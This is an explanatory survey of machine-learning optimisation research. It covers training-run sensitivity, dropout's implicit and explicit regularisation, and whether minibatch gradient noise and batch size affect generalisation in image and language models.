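Two training runs that differ only in the order of their data reach different weights, but so do runs with the same order and almost identical starting weights. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that during an early "chaotic" phase, extremely small changes reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This effect fades rapidly as training continues.

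Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that this sensitivity has no lower limit. They first trained a network with two tanh units and four weights on eight random points, using full-batch GD at a learning rate of 2.5. Some starting weights led to a state where the two units were identical, and others to one where they were mirror images. The two sets of starting weights were mixed together at every scale they examined.

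To measure the mixing, they estimated the chance that shifting the starting weights by a distance ε changes the outcome. Where a smooth boundary separates two valleys, this chance is proportional to ε, so halving the shift halves the chance. In the small network, it was proportional to ε^0.0126, so halving the chance would require a shift about 10²⁴ times smaller.

They then trained a VGG image classifier on handwritten digits, half of them with corrupted labels, and kept the batch order the same in every run. Training from a grid of 65,025 starting points reached 1,772 different end states, identified by which neurons in the last hidden layer had collapsed to zero. Flipping only the last bit of one weight could change the outcome, with 60.7% of such runs ending in one particular state and the rest in others. The chance of a different outcome stayed about the same as the changes to the starting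 weights shrank by ten orders of magnitude, even on a processor that repeats every calculation exactly.

*L'Intelligenza artificiale è imprevedibile per una ragione matematica* (Pace, 2026) reports that a study led by Gong, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reached the same conclusion. In the article, Gong notes that researchers have often blamed differences between runs on outside sources of randomness, such as data order or small numerical errors.

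These results concern which end state a run reaches and provide little information about how good that state is. Ly and Gong report that performance was similar across runs, and that the learning rate that scrambled the outcomes also gave the best average accuracy. Their theory doesn't predict how much accuracy should vary. The network had tanh units and was trained on heavily corrupted labels, so the same degree of mixing may not occur in ordinary training, though they expect it to be common.

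The size of the variation also depends on the task. The choice of batches hardly mattered in the parity experiments, but the BERT models that differed only in their random seed varied widely on unusual sentences.

A single run with each data order can't show that one order is better than another. Suppose accuracy varies between runs of the same set-up with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The difference between two averages of m runs then has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/m), so it takes 32 runs with each order for a true gain of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors.

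## What does dropout do that minibatch noise does not?

Dropout, which Hinton and co-authors introduced in 2012, changes the network itself during training, while sampling and shuffling change only which examples are used at each step. For every example at every step, the training program switches each unit off with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each unit's average output the same. With p = 0.5, the remaining units' outputs double. After training, all units stay on and their outputs are not rescaled.

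### The penalty in linear regression

The effect is easiest to calculate when dropout acts on the inputs of a linear model. Let mⱼ be the random multiplier for input j, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Its average is 1 and its variance is p/(1 − p). The model's output is now the sum of wⱼxⱼmⱼ. On average this equals the ordinary output f, and its variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of wⱼ²xⱼ², because the multipliers are independent. The average of a squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, so for a target y the expected loss is

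(f − y)² + p/(1 − p) × (sum of wⱼ²xⱼ²)

The loss here is the plain squared error, without the factor of ½.

Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, and p = 0.5. The weights (1, 1) fit it exactly. With dropout, the output is 4 if both inputs survive, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. The errors are 2, 0 and −2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the expected loss is 2. The weights (2, 0) also fit exactly, but with dropout the output is 4 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected loss is 4. Dropout therefore favours spreading the weight over both inputs.

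GD without dropout would stay at (2, 0) if it started there, because the slope there is zero. Dropout removes this dependence on the starting point, but it also lowers the model's output. The expected loss is lowest at (2/3, 2/3), where the full model outputs 1.33 instead of 2. With p = 0.1, the best weights are about 0.95 each and the output is 1.89.

Training on a single example produces no minibatch noise, but dropout still keeps the weights moving. At (2/3, 2/3), the output is 2.67 when both inputs survive, so the update lowers both weights. When only one survives, the output is 1.33 and the update raises that input's weight. These gradients cancel on average but not at any one step. Minibatch noise vanishes once the model fits every example, but dropout noise lasts because the thinned models cannot all fit the same example.

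### Penalty and noise in deep networks

For classifiers, the penalty also depends on how certain the predictions are. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that in generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, dropout acts to first order like a penalty on squared weights after the inputs are rescaled using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data constrain each weight.

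Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended the calculation to deep networks. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of a hidden layer, dropout on that layer raises the expected loss by approximately

½ × p/(1 − p) × (sum of hⱼ² × second derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ)

For linear regression, the second derivative is 2wⱼ², which gives the exact penalty above. For cross-entropy, the main part of the second derivative contains a factor q(1 − q) for each class, where q is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so dropout mostly penalises sensitivity in predictions the network is unsure of.

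Wei and colleagues call this penalty explicit because it changes the average loss. To test whether the noise also has an implicit effect, they averaged the loss over k random draws of dropout for each example, which leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by k. They trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, on the Penn Treebank, a text collection of 887,521 tokens (words or pieces of words). Validation results got worse as k rose. Adding noise back to the runs with k = 4 restored the results of ordinary dropout, which is good evidence that the noise itself helped.

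They could also replace dropout entirely with the calculated penalty and artificial noise. The table gives the best validation perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Ordinary penalty on squared weights | 112.0 |
| Dropout's calculated penalty, without the noise | 84.5 |
| The calculated penalty with artificial noise | 73.0 |
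| Dropout | 73.8 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement here and the noise for the rest. With more data, the noise no longer mattered. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with ordinary dropout and 23.14 with four dropout draws per example.

Dropout's penalty also remains at small learning rates, where the implicit penalty of minibatch SGD becomes negligible. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derived the modified loss for dropout on the last hidden layer. It contains the penalty above, which does not depend on the learning rate η, and a learning-rate term like the one in SGD's modified loss.

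They tested this with full-batch GD on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, at a learning rate of 0.005. Test accuracy was 79% without dropout and above 88% with it. Replacing dropout with the penalty, added to the loss, gave almost the same accuracy as dropout, while the learning-rate term alone helped only slightly. The noise therefore mattered less than it did on the Penn Treebank, perhaps because the tasks and learning rates were very different.

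### Units that do the same job

The dropout penalty is smaller when hidden units share their contribution to the output evenly. Suppose two units together contribute 2 to the output on one example and 4 on another. If each unit contributes half on both examples, the squared contributions add up to 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10. If one unit contributes the full 2 on the first example and the other contributes the full 4 on the second, they add up to 4 + 16 = 20.

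Zhang and Xu saw this in a network with 1,000 tanh units. They first trained it without dropout until the loss was small, then either switched dropout on or added the penalty to the loss. Both changes moved the network away from its minimum and towards a solution in which the units' incoming weights pointed in only a few directions. Training with batches of two and no dropout did not have this effect.

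This shows that dropout can move a network off a solution that already fits the data. The comparison with minibatch noise is less conclusive because the learning rate was at most 0.001, and Chen and colleagues found groups of near-identical neurons after ordinary SGD at much higher rates.

### Does dropout lead to flat minima?

Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, trained four networks with full-batch gradients, so that dropout was the only source of noise during training. They then measured how quickly the loss rose along a random direction, scaled to the size of the weights. The loss rose more slowly around the solutions found with dropout, and test accuracy was higher:

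| Task and network | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| 2,048 images from CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| All of CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 34.1% | 54.7% |
| Translation (2,048 examples), transformer | 34.7% | 49.3% |

The dropout noise was stronger in directions of higher curvature, much like minibatch noise, which might explain the flatness. But the last two networks did not fit their training data when trained with dropout, so they differ from their counterparts trained without dropout in more than flatness. The accuracy gains could come directly from the penalty.

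Zhang and Xu also give a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks. If a network fits the data perfectly and the penalty has a non-zero slope there, then training on the loss plus the penalty starts to lower the trace of the Hessian. The theorem does not give the size of the fall, which can be very small, as in a model with one hidden unit that outputs uv, with an input of 1 and a target of 1. With p = 0.1, training settles where uv = 0.9, because the surviving unit's output is then scaled up to exactly 1. When the unit drops out, neither weight receives a gradient, so the noise vanishes on the curve uv = 0.9 and nothing moves the weights along it. Training from (u, v) = (10, 0.1) with tiny steps ends near (10, 0.09), and the trace falls only from 100.01 to 100.006.

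### When the network needs every unit

The two-unit ReLU solution to XOR, which outputs the first unit minus twice the second, has zero loss without dropout. With p = 0.5, both units are present a quarter of the time. At the input (1, 1) they contribute 2 and −2 without dropout. If only one survives, dropout doubles its contribution, so the output is 4 or −4 instead of 0. The expected loss, averaged over the four inputs, is 2.5. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so training with dropout will not stay at the exact solution.

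A network trained with dropout can still find a weaker solution. If the output bias is 2/3, one unit is on only at (0, 0) and another is on only at (1, 1), the network can output 1/3 where the target is 0 and 2/3 where it is 1. Its expected loss is then 0.17, and rounding its outputs gives the correct answers. Making the network wider also helps, since replacing each unit of the exact solution with 100 copies that divide its outgoing weight equally cuts the expected loss from 2.5 to 0.025.

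Dropout can also make a plateau permanent. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) studied a two-layer student network trained to match a teacher network, using a fresh example at every step. Early in training, every student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally, and the error stops falling. Without dropout this state is unstable, so the units eventually specialise and the error falls again. They calculated that, for small learning rates and a student and teacher of equal size, strong enough dropout makes the state stable, so the student never leaves it.

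Staying on the plateau is not always worse. When the labels were very noisy, a student that kept 70% of its units at each step and stayed on the plateau had a lower final error than one that kept 96% and specialised. In the model, dropout makes the units' random errors less alike, so they partly cancel in the output. With little label noise, almost no dropout worked best. Very early in training, dropout gave no benefit if the learning rate was well chosen.

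### Language models that see each example once

Developers usually train large language models on so much text that each passage appears only once. Such a model has little chance to overfit, which removes the main reason for a penalty. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout still helps. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, which learn to predict the next token. Across dropout rates from 0 to 0.3, the models trained without dropout did best. Using dropout for only the first 35% of the steps was also worse than using none.

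That last result conflicts with earlier work on images. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, trained small networks on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and used dropout only at the start, for 50 epochs by default. These are averages over three runs:

| Network | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: throughout | Accuracy: early only | Training loss: none | Training loss: early only |
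|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 67.9% | 74.3% | 3.443 | 3.394 |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 3.635 | 3.591 |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 3.411 | 3.378 |

Early dropout lowered the final training loss, so it helped optimisation. The proposed explanation is that it reduces the effect of minibatch noise. For about the first 1,000 steps, batch gradients computed with dropout pointed closer to the gradient of the whole training set than those computed without. Dropout biases the gradient because it trains thinned networks, but it also made the gradients vary less from batch to batch. The benefit faded when the batch size rose from 4,096 to 8,192, which is expected if dropout counters sampling noise. The gains are small, though, and a larger network, ViT-B, did not improve.

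Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, tried to reproduce this with a language model of about 50 million weights. On a large collection of web text, the perplexity was 2.29 without dropout, 2.34 with constant dropout and 2.26 when the rate fell smoothly from 0.1 to 0 over the first 5,000 steps. Switching dropout off abruptly after 5,000 steps gave 2.33. They call the gain minor, and the results for the different schedules fall on both sides of the baseline.

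They also found that dropout made the gradients vary more between batches throughout training, the opposite of what happened on ImageNet. So even if early dropout helps language models a little, reduced gradient noise is probably not the reason. On Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller collection that the model saw many times, constant dropout lowered perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88.

Dropping whole layers may suit large models better than dropping units. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) skipped randomly chosen transformer layers for each text sequence, which also reduces computation. Skipping layers at a constant rate made the validation loss worse at every model size they tested. The best schedule skipped later layers more often than early ones and reduced the rate to zero by the end of training. Compared with training without dropout, this schedule lowered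 the loss from 1.953 to 1.951 for a model with 906 million weights, using 5% less computation, and from 1.849 to 1.836 for one with 1.8 billion, using 15% less. For a model with 3.9 billion weights, it raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745, using 20% less computation.

The 3.9-billion-weight model trained with dropout also worked much better when every other layer was removed after training. Its loss was 2.129, while the loss of the model trained without dropout rose to 6.446.

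Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that noise early in training makes the network explore, and that the falling dropout rate then lets it settle. They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on noise, in which the network effectively grows deeper during training. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

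## Do large networks need gradient noise to generalise?

The gap in test accuracy between small and large batches need not come from gradient noise, because the batch size also affects the number of updates. With 50,000 training images and 300 epochs, SGD with batches of 128 takes about 117,000 updates, while GD takes only 300. The best learning rate also changes with the batch size, and researchers have spent years tuning the standard settings for small batches. A fair test has to give large batches enough updates and a learning rate tuned for them.

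### Equal numbers of updates

In their 2020 comparison of batch sizes, Smith and colleagues gave each one 9,765 updates and searched for the learning rate with the best test accuracy. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with momentum:

| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 512 | 100 | 94.2% | 0.171 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 |
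| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Training loss was lower with batches of 32,768 than with batches of 2,048, but test accuracy was 5 points worse. The drop in test accuracy was therefore not caused by a failure to train.

With the same number of updates, larger batches train for more epochs, which could itself cause overfitting. Smith and colleagues tested this by training with batches of 16,384 for fewer updates, but accuracy did not improve. Accuracy also fell at very large batch sizes in a bigger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, in an LSTM and in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

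The table does not show how much noise is best. Batches of 8,192 worked best with a learning rate of 4 (counting the boost from momentum), which gives a temperature, η/B, of about 0.0005. Batches of 16,384 worked best with a rate of 32, which gives four times the temperature, about 0.002, but they still did 2 points worse. However, temperature is a poor guide to training near the stability limit, where the best rates for very large batches lie.

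High learning rates seem to help mostly early in training. Smith and colleagues varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs, using batches of 64. As training got longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. When they tuned the starting and final rates separately, the best starting rate for test accuracy stopped changing at 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. They attribute the benefit to the noise that comes with a high rate. Because the batch size was fixed, this experiment cannot separate the noise from the other effects of large steps.

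They also warn that their conclusions apply to the type of learning-rate schedule they used. With enough computing power, someone might design a schedule that works equally well but does not fit the pattern.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match SGD with GD whatever the cost. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and added ingredients in turn:

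| Training | Updates | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| GD, same settings and epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| GD for ten times as long, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| The same, with a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training closed more than half of the 20-point gap. The new schedule raised the learning rate to 0.4 over 400 steps and then lowered it to 0.1.

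Clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length. A gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but becomes 20 times shorter, as if the learning rate had dropped from 0.4 to 0.02 for that step. This limits the damage when the loss spikes at the edge of stability. With clipping, GD reached about the same training loss as SGD but generalised worse, getting about 6% of new images wrong against 4% for SGD.

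The penalty on large gradients is the same one that appears in the modified loss for reshuffled SGD. Geiping and colleagues calculated it on fixed blocks of 32 images, so it added no randomness. Doubling the learning rate helped only when combined with the penalty, and the two together removed about 30% of the remaining errors. Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only to 95.81%, which fits the idea that SGD already has it.

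These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove this randomness from training, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered copies of each image beforehand and kept them fixed. GD then reached 95.11% with no randomness in its updates, and SGD on the same enlarged set reached 95.20%. They also trained four other image networks with almost the same settings, and GD did slightly better than SGD on three of them and slightly worse on the fourth.

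Tuning can matter more than the choice between SGD and GD. Without data augmentation, SGD with its usual settings reached 84.32% accuracy and GD reached 89.17%, but doubling SGD's learning rate raised its accuracy to 90.07%.

Noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this data set, though it may still be useful. Clipping and longer training were enough for GD to fit the training data, but it caught up with SGD only when Geiping and colleagues added a penalty that imitates the average effect of small batches. This also took much more computation, because GD ran for ten times as many epochs and the penalty roughly doubles the computation in each one.

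The batches also do not have to be random. When SGD reused the same batches in the same order every epoch, its accuracy fell only to 95.25%. Most of that drop came from batch normalisation. With group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in a batch, accuracy was 94.44% with fixed batches and 94.55% with reshuffled ones.

### Which effect of small batches closes the gap?

In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022), Novack, Kaur and colleagues compared several penalties on four image data sets. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and 5,120 images, then added each penalty to the large-batch runs. They calculated the penalties on blocks of 128 images and tuned the learning rate and penalty strength for each method.

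| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% | 93.7% |
| Batches of 5,120 | 90.0% | 66.5% | 27.7% | 90.4% |
| 5,120 with gradient penalty | 92.0% | 70.2% | 37.8% | 92.8% |
| 5,120 with Fisher penalty | 91.8% | 71.2% | 40.3% | 93.7% |
| 5,120 with average Jacobian penalty | 90.4% | 66.0% | 22.9% | 91.8% |
| 5,120 with random Jacobian penalty | 90.5% | 66.4% | 26.1% | 92.1% |

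The gradient penalty is the one Geiping and colleagues used. The Fisher penalty is the same except that it draws each label at random from the network's own predictions. The two Jacobian penalties use the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and ignore how wrong the outputs are.

The gradient penalty and the Jacobian penalties weight examples differently. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient is the slope of the outputs multiplied by the error in the predicted probabilities. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, that error is 0.01, so the example hardly affects the gradient penalty. An example with a probability of 0.5 affects it much more. The Jacobian penalties don't weight examples by this error, and they recovered little or none of the lost accuracy. Dropout's penalty, like the gradient penalty, concentrates on uncertain predictions.

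The blocks have to be small. With blocks of 2,560 images on CIFAR-100, the gradient penalty gave 64.2%, worse than large batches without a penalty. Going from 128 images to 2,560 shrinks the noise's contribution to a block's squared gradient 20-fold, which leaves something close to a penalty on the full gradient, and GD already has that. The Fisher penalty with large blocks still gave 37.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, so the failure was not complete.

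Novack and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, but it worked on only one data set. Noise makes gradients longer. Suppose the full gradient has length 1 and the noise variance of a single example, summed over all the weights, is 1,000. The typical gradient length is then about 3.0 for a batch of 128 and about 1.1 for a batch of 5,120, so at the same learning rate SGD takes steps 2.7 times as long with the smaller batch. To copy this, Novack and colleagues rescaled the large batch's gradient to the length of a small block's gradient, keeping its direction. On CIFAR-10 this almost closed the gap, with 92.2% against 92.3% for small batches, but on CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.4% against 71.2%.

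They warn against theories tested only on CIFAR-10, and all of Geiping and colleagues' results come from that data set. The penalty carries over to harder data, at least for batches of 5,120, but it is less clear whether fully deterministic training would match SGD on that data.

### When noise helps and when it hurts

*On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) uses a simple classifier to work out when batch size matters. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, one of many inputs. The loss for an example is zero once the classifier gets it right by a set margin, so training stops when every example reaches that margin.

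Noise pushes the irrelevant weights to a size proportional to the temperature T = η/B. To classify an example correctly in spite of them, the useful weight times |x₁| has to outweigh this interference. The hardest example is the one closest to the boundary, at x₁ = 0. With P training examples, its distance from the boundary shrinks as P^(−γ), where γ depends on how many examples lie near the boundary. The useful weight must therefore grow to about

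T × P^γ

If γ = ½, a training set 100 times as large makes the useful weight ten times as large.

This description fails in two cases. If the temperature is well below the margin, the irrelevant weights are too small to matter and SGD behaves like GD. If the batch is too large, the first step alone, which moves the useful weight by about η, takes it past the size that noise would have required. Setting η equal to (η/B) × P^γ gives the batch size at which this begins:

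B = P^γ

Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For the digits, the critical batch size grew as about P^0.2, where P is the number of training examples, so 100 times as much data raised it only 2.5 times.

More noise did not always lower test error. In one version of the simple classifier, training on the full batch with a very large learning rate gave the lowest test error and fitted nearly all the data in a single step. In one set of runs with the convolutional network, stopping training early removed most of the effect of batch size and learning rate on test error, so noise there seems to have had little benefit that early stopping could not provide.

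Whether noise helps also depends on the starting weights and the amount of data. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, trained networks until the loss was exactly zero, so too few updates could not explain the results. When they scaled a convolutional network so that tiny changes in its weights could fit 1,024 images, extra noise increased test error. With more images, high temperatures began to help. The temperature at which noise started to improve results fell roughly as 1/√P, where P is the number of training images, so four times as much data roughly halved it.

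In these networks, lowering the starting scale and raising the temperature could also have opposite effects on test error. Pesme and colleagues' result for diagonal linear networks, where noise always acted like a smaller starting scale, therefore does not hold here.

### Training that sees each example once

All these experiments reuse a limited training set. In single-pass training, which is common for large language models, every batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient on new data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether noise still helps in this case.

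"Beyond Implicit Bias: The Insignificance of SGD Noise in Online Learning" compares training in a single pass, where the network sees each example once, with training repeatedly on a small subset of the data. The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. The subsets held 50,000 images and about 100 million tokens. A third experiment imitated single-pass training with ten epochs on ImageNet. When the data repeated, large batches learned faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than small ones. In a single pass, large batches had the lower loss at every stage for the same number of updates.

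Large batches could do better because they take a different path to a better solution, or because small batches take roughly the same path with more noise. To test which, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 updates. The loss dropped sharply, then followed a time-shifted version of the curve from a run that had used 512 from the start. When they switched from 512 to 64, the loss jumped up to the small-batch curve and followed it.

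Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared predictions. They measured the distance between two models on each example as half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If one model gives two classes 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.2. After switching from small to large batches, a model was as close to a large-batch model with the same loss as two large-batch models with different random seeds were to each other. A model that kept using small batches was farther from the large-batch model.

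This is good evidence that noise in single-pass training does not lead to a different kind of solution, but it is not direct evidence about GD, because even the large batches have some noise. Vyas and colleagues also prove that on a quadratic loss with noise of constant strength, SGD's average position is the same as GD's and the noise only raises the expected loss. Their proof does not cover the drift towards flat minima, which requires curvature or noise that varies with the parameters.

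A small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m, so regularisation can help in a single pass even though noise did not. The limited room for overfitting in single-pass training may therefore not be enough to explain why noise didn't help.

Small batches still make more progress per example. Larger batches did worse on CIFAR-5m when compared at the same number of examples seen instead of the same number of updates. An update with a batch of 512 processes eight times as many examples as one with a batch of 64 but does not make eight times the progress.

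### Batch size and optimiser in language models

Recent work on language models mostly concerns how large a batch can become before it wastes data. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed until the batch reaches the critical batch size, which depends on the update rule as well as the gradient noise.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, compared Adam with SGD plus momentum on a language model with 160 million weights. Researchers had widely reported that SGD trains such models badly. With 1.3 billion training tokens and a tuned learning rate and momentum, SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but fell behind as the batch grew. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, about 2,500 at a batch size of 1,024 against 40,000 at 64. With longer training at the larger batch sizes, SGD improved a great deal and the gap narrowed.

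Large-batch SGD is therefore slow in this setting rather than stuck at a worse solution. Larger batches help Adam make more progress per update but hardly help SGD, whose critical batch size Srećković and colleagues put close to 1. With batches of 8 and 16, SGD even beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. At large batch sizes, SGD diverged without gradient clipping, which also helped full-batch training on images.

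*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) compared three optimisers at much larger batch sizes, from 25 to 100 million tokens. One was AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, and the other two were newer methods, Muon and SOAP. Muon rescales the update for a whole weight matrix so that all directions in the update have about the same strength. SOAP rotates the gradient to axes along which its entries are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.

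These are average benchmark scores for a model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token, trained on 3 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

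Tripling the batch size cut the number of updates from about 120,000 to just over 40,000 and barely changed Muon's scores. If gradient noise mattered for the quality of such models, large batches should have done clearly worse.

However, the runs with larger batches began with batches of 2 million tokens and doubled the batch size in stages, raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Khona and colleagues expect the critical batch size to grow as the loss falls, which would make small batches more efficient early on. The experiment doesn't rule out a separate benefit from noise early in training.

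They compared the methods without this gradual increase at up to 100 million tokens. Muon and SOAP remained stable, with a slight advantage for SOAP, while AdamW got worse at large batch sizes. The researchers suggest that AdamW sets poor step sizes when there is little noise, but they did not test this.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its root mean square. If the average is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the weight moves by about 0.1 times the learning rate. A batch 100 times as large cuts the noise to 0.1, and the weight moves by 0.71 times the learning rate. With no noise, every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Noise therefore makes Adam take smaller steps on weights whose gradients are small and uncertain. This benefit would be specific to Adam's formula, and a different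 optimiser could make the noise unnecessary.

The nominal batch size can also make gradient noise look smaller than it is. Models of this type send each token to only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. If 6 of 128 experts process each token, a batch of 25 million tokens gives each expert about 1.2 million. The experts hold most of the weights, so most of the network trains with far more noise than the shared layers do.

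Muon's advantage at large batch sizes may not hold at every scale. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, a 2025 paper that includes tests on a language model with 320 million weights, found that Muon generally needed fewer updates and gradient computations than AdamW to reach a target loss, but that its lead narrowed at the largest batch sizes. Khona and colleagues expect larger models to have higher critical batch sizes, which could explain why Muon kept its lead in their experiments.
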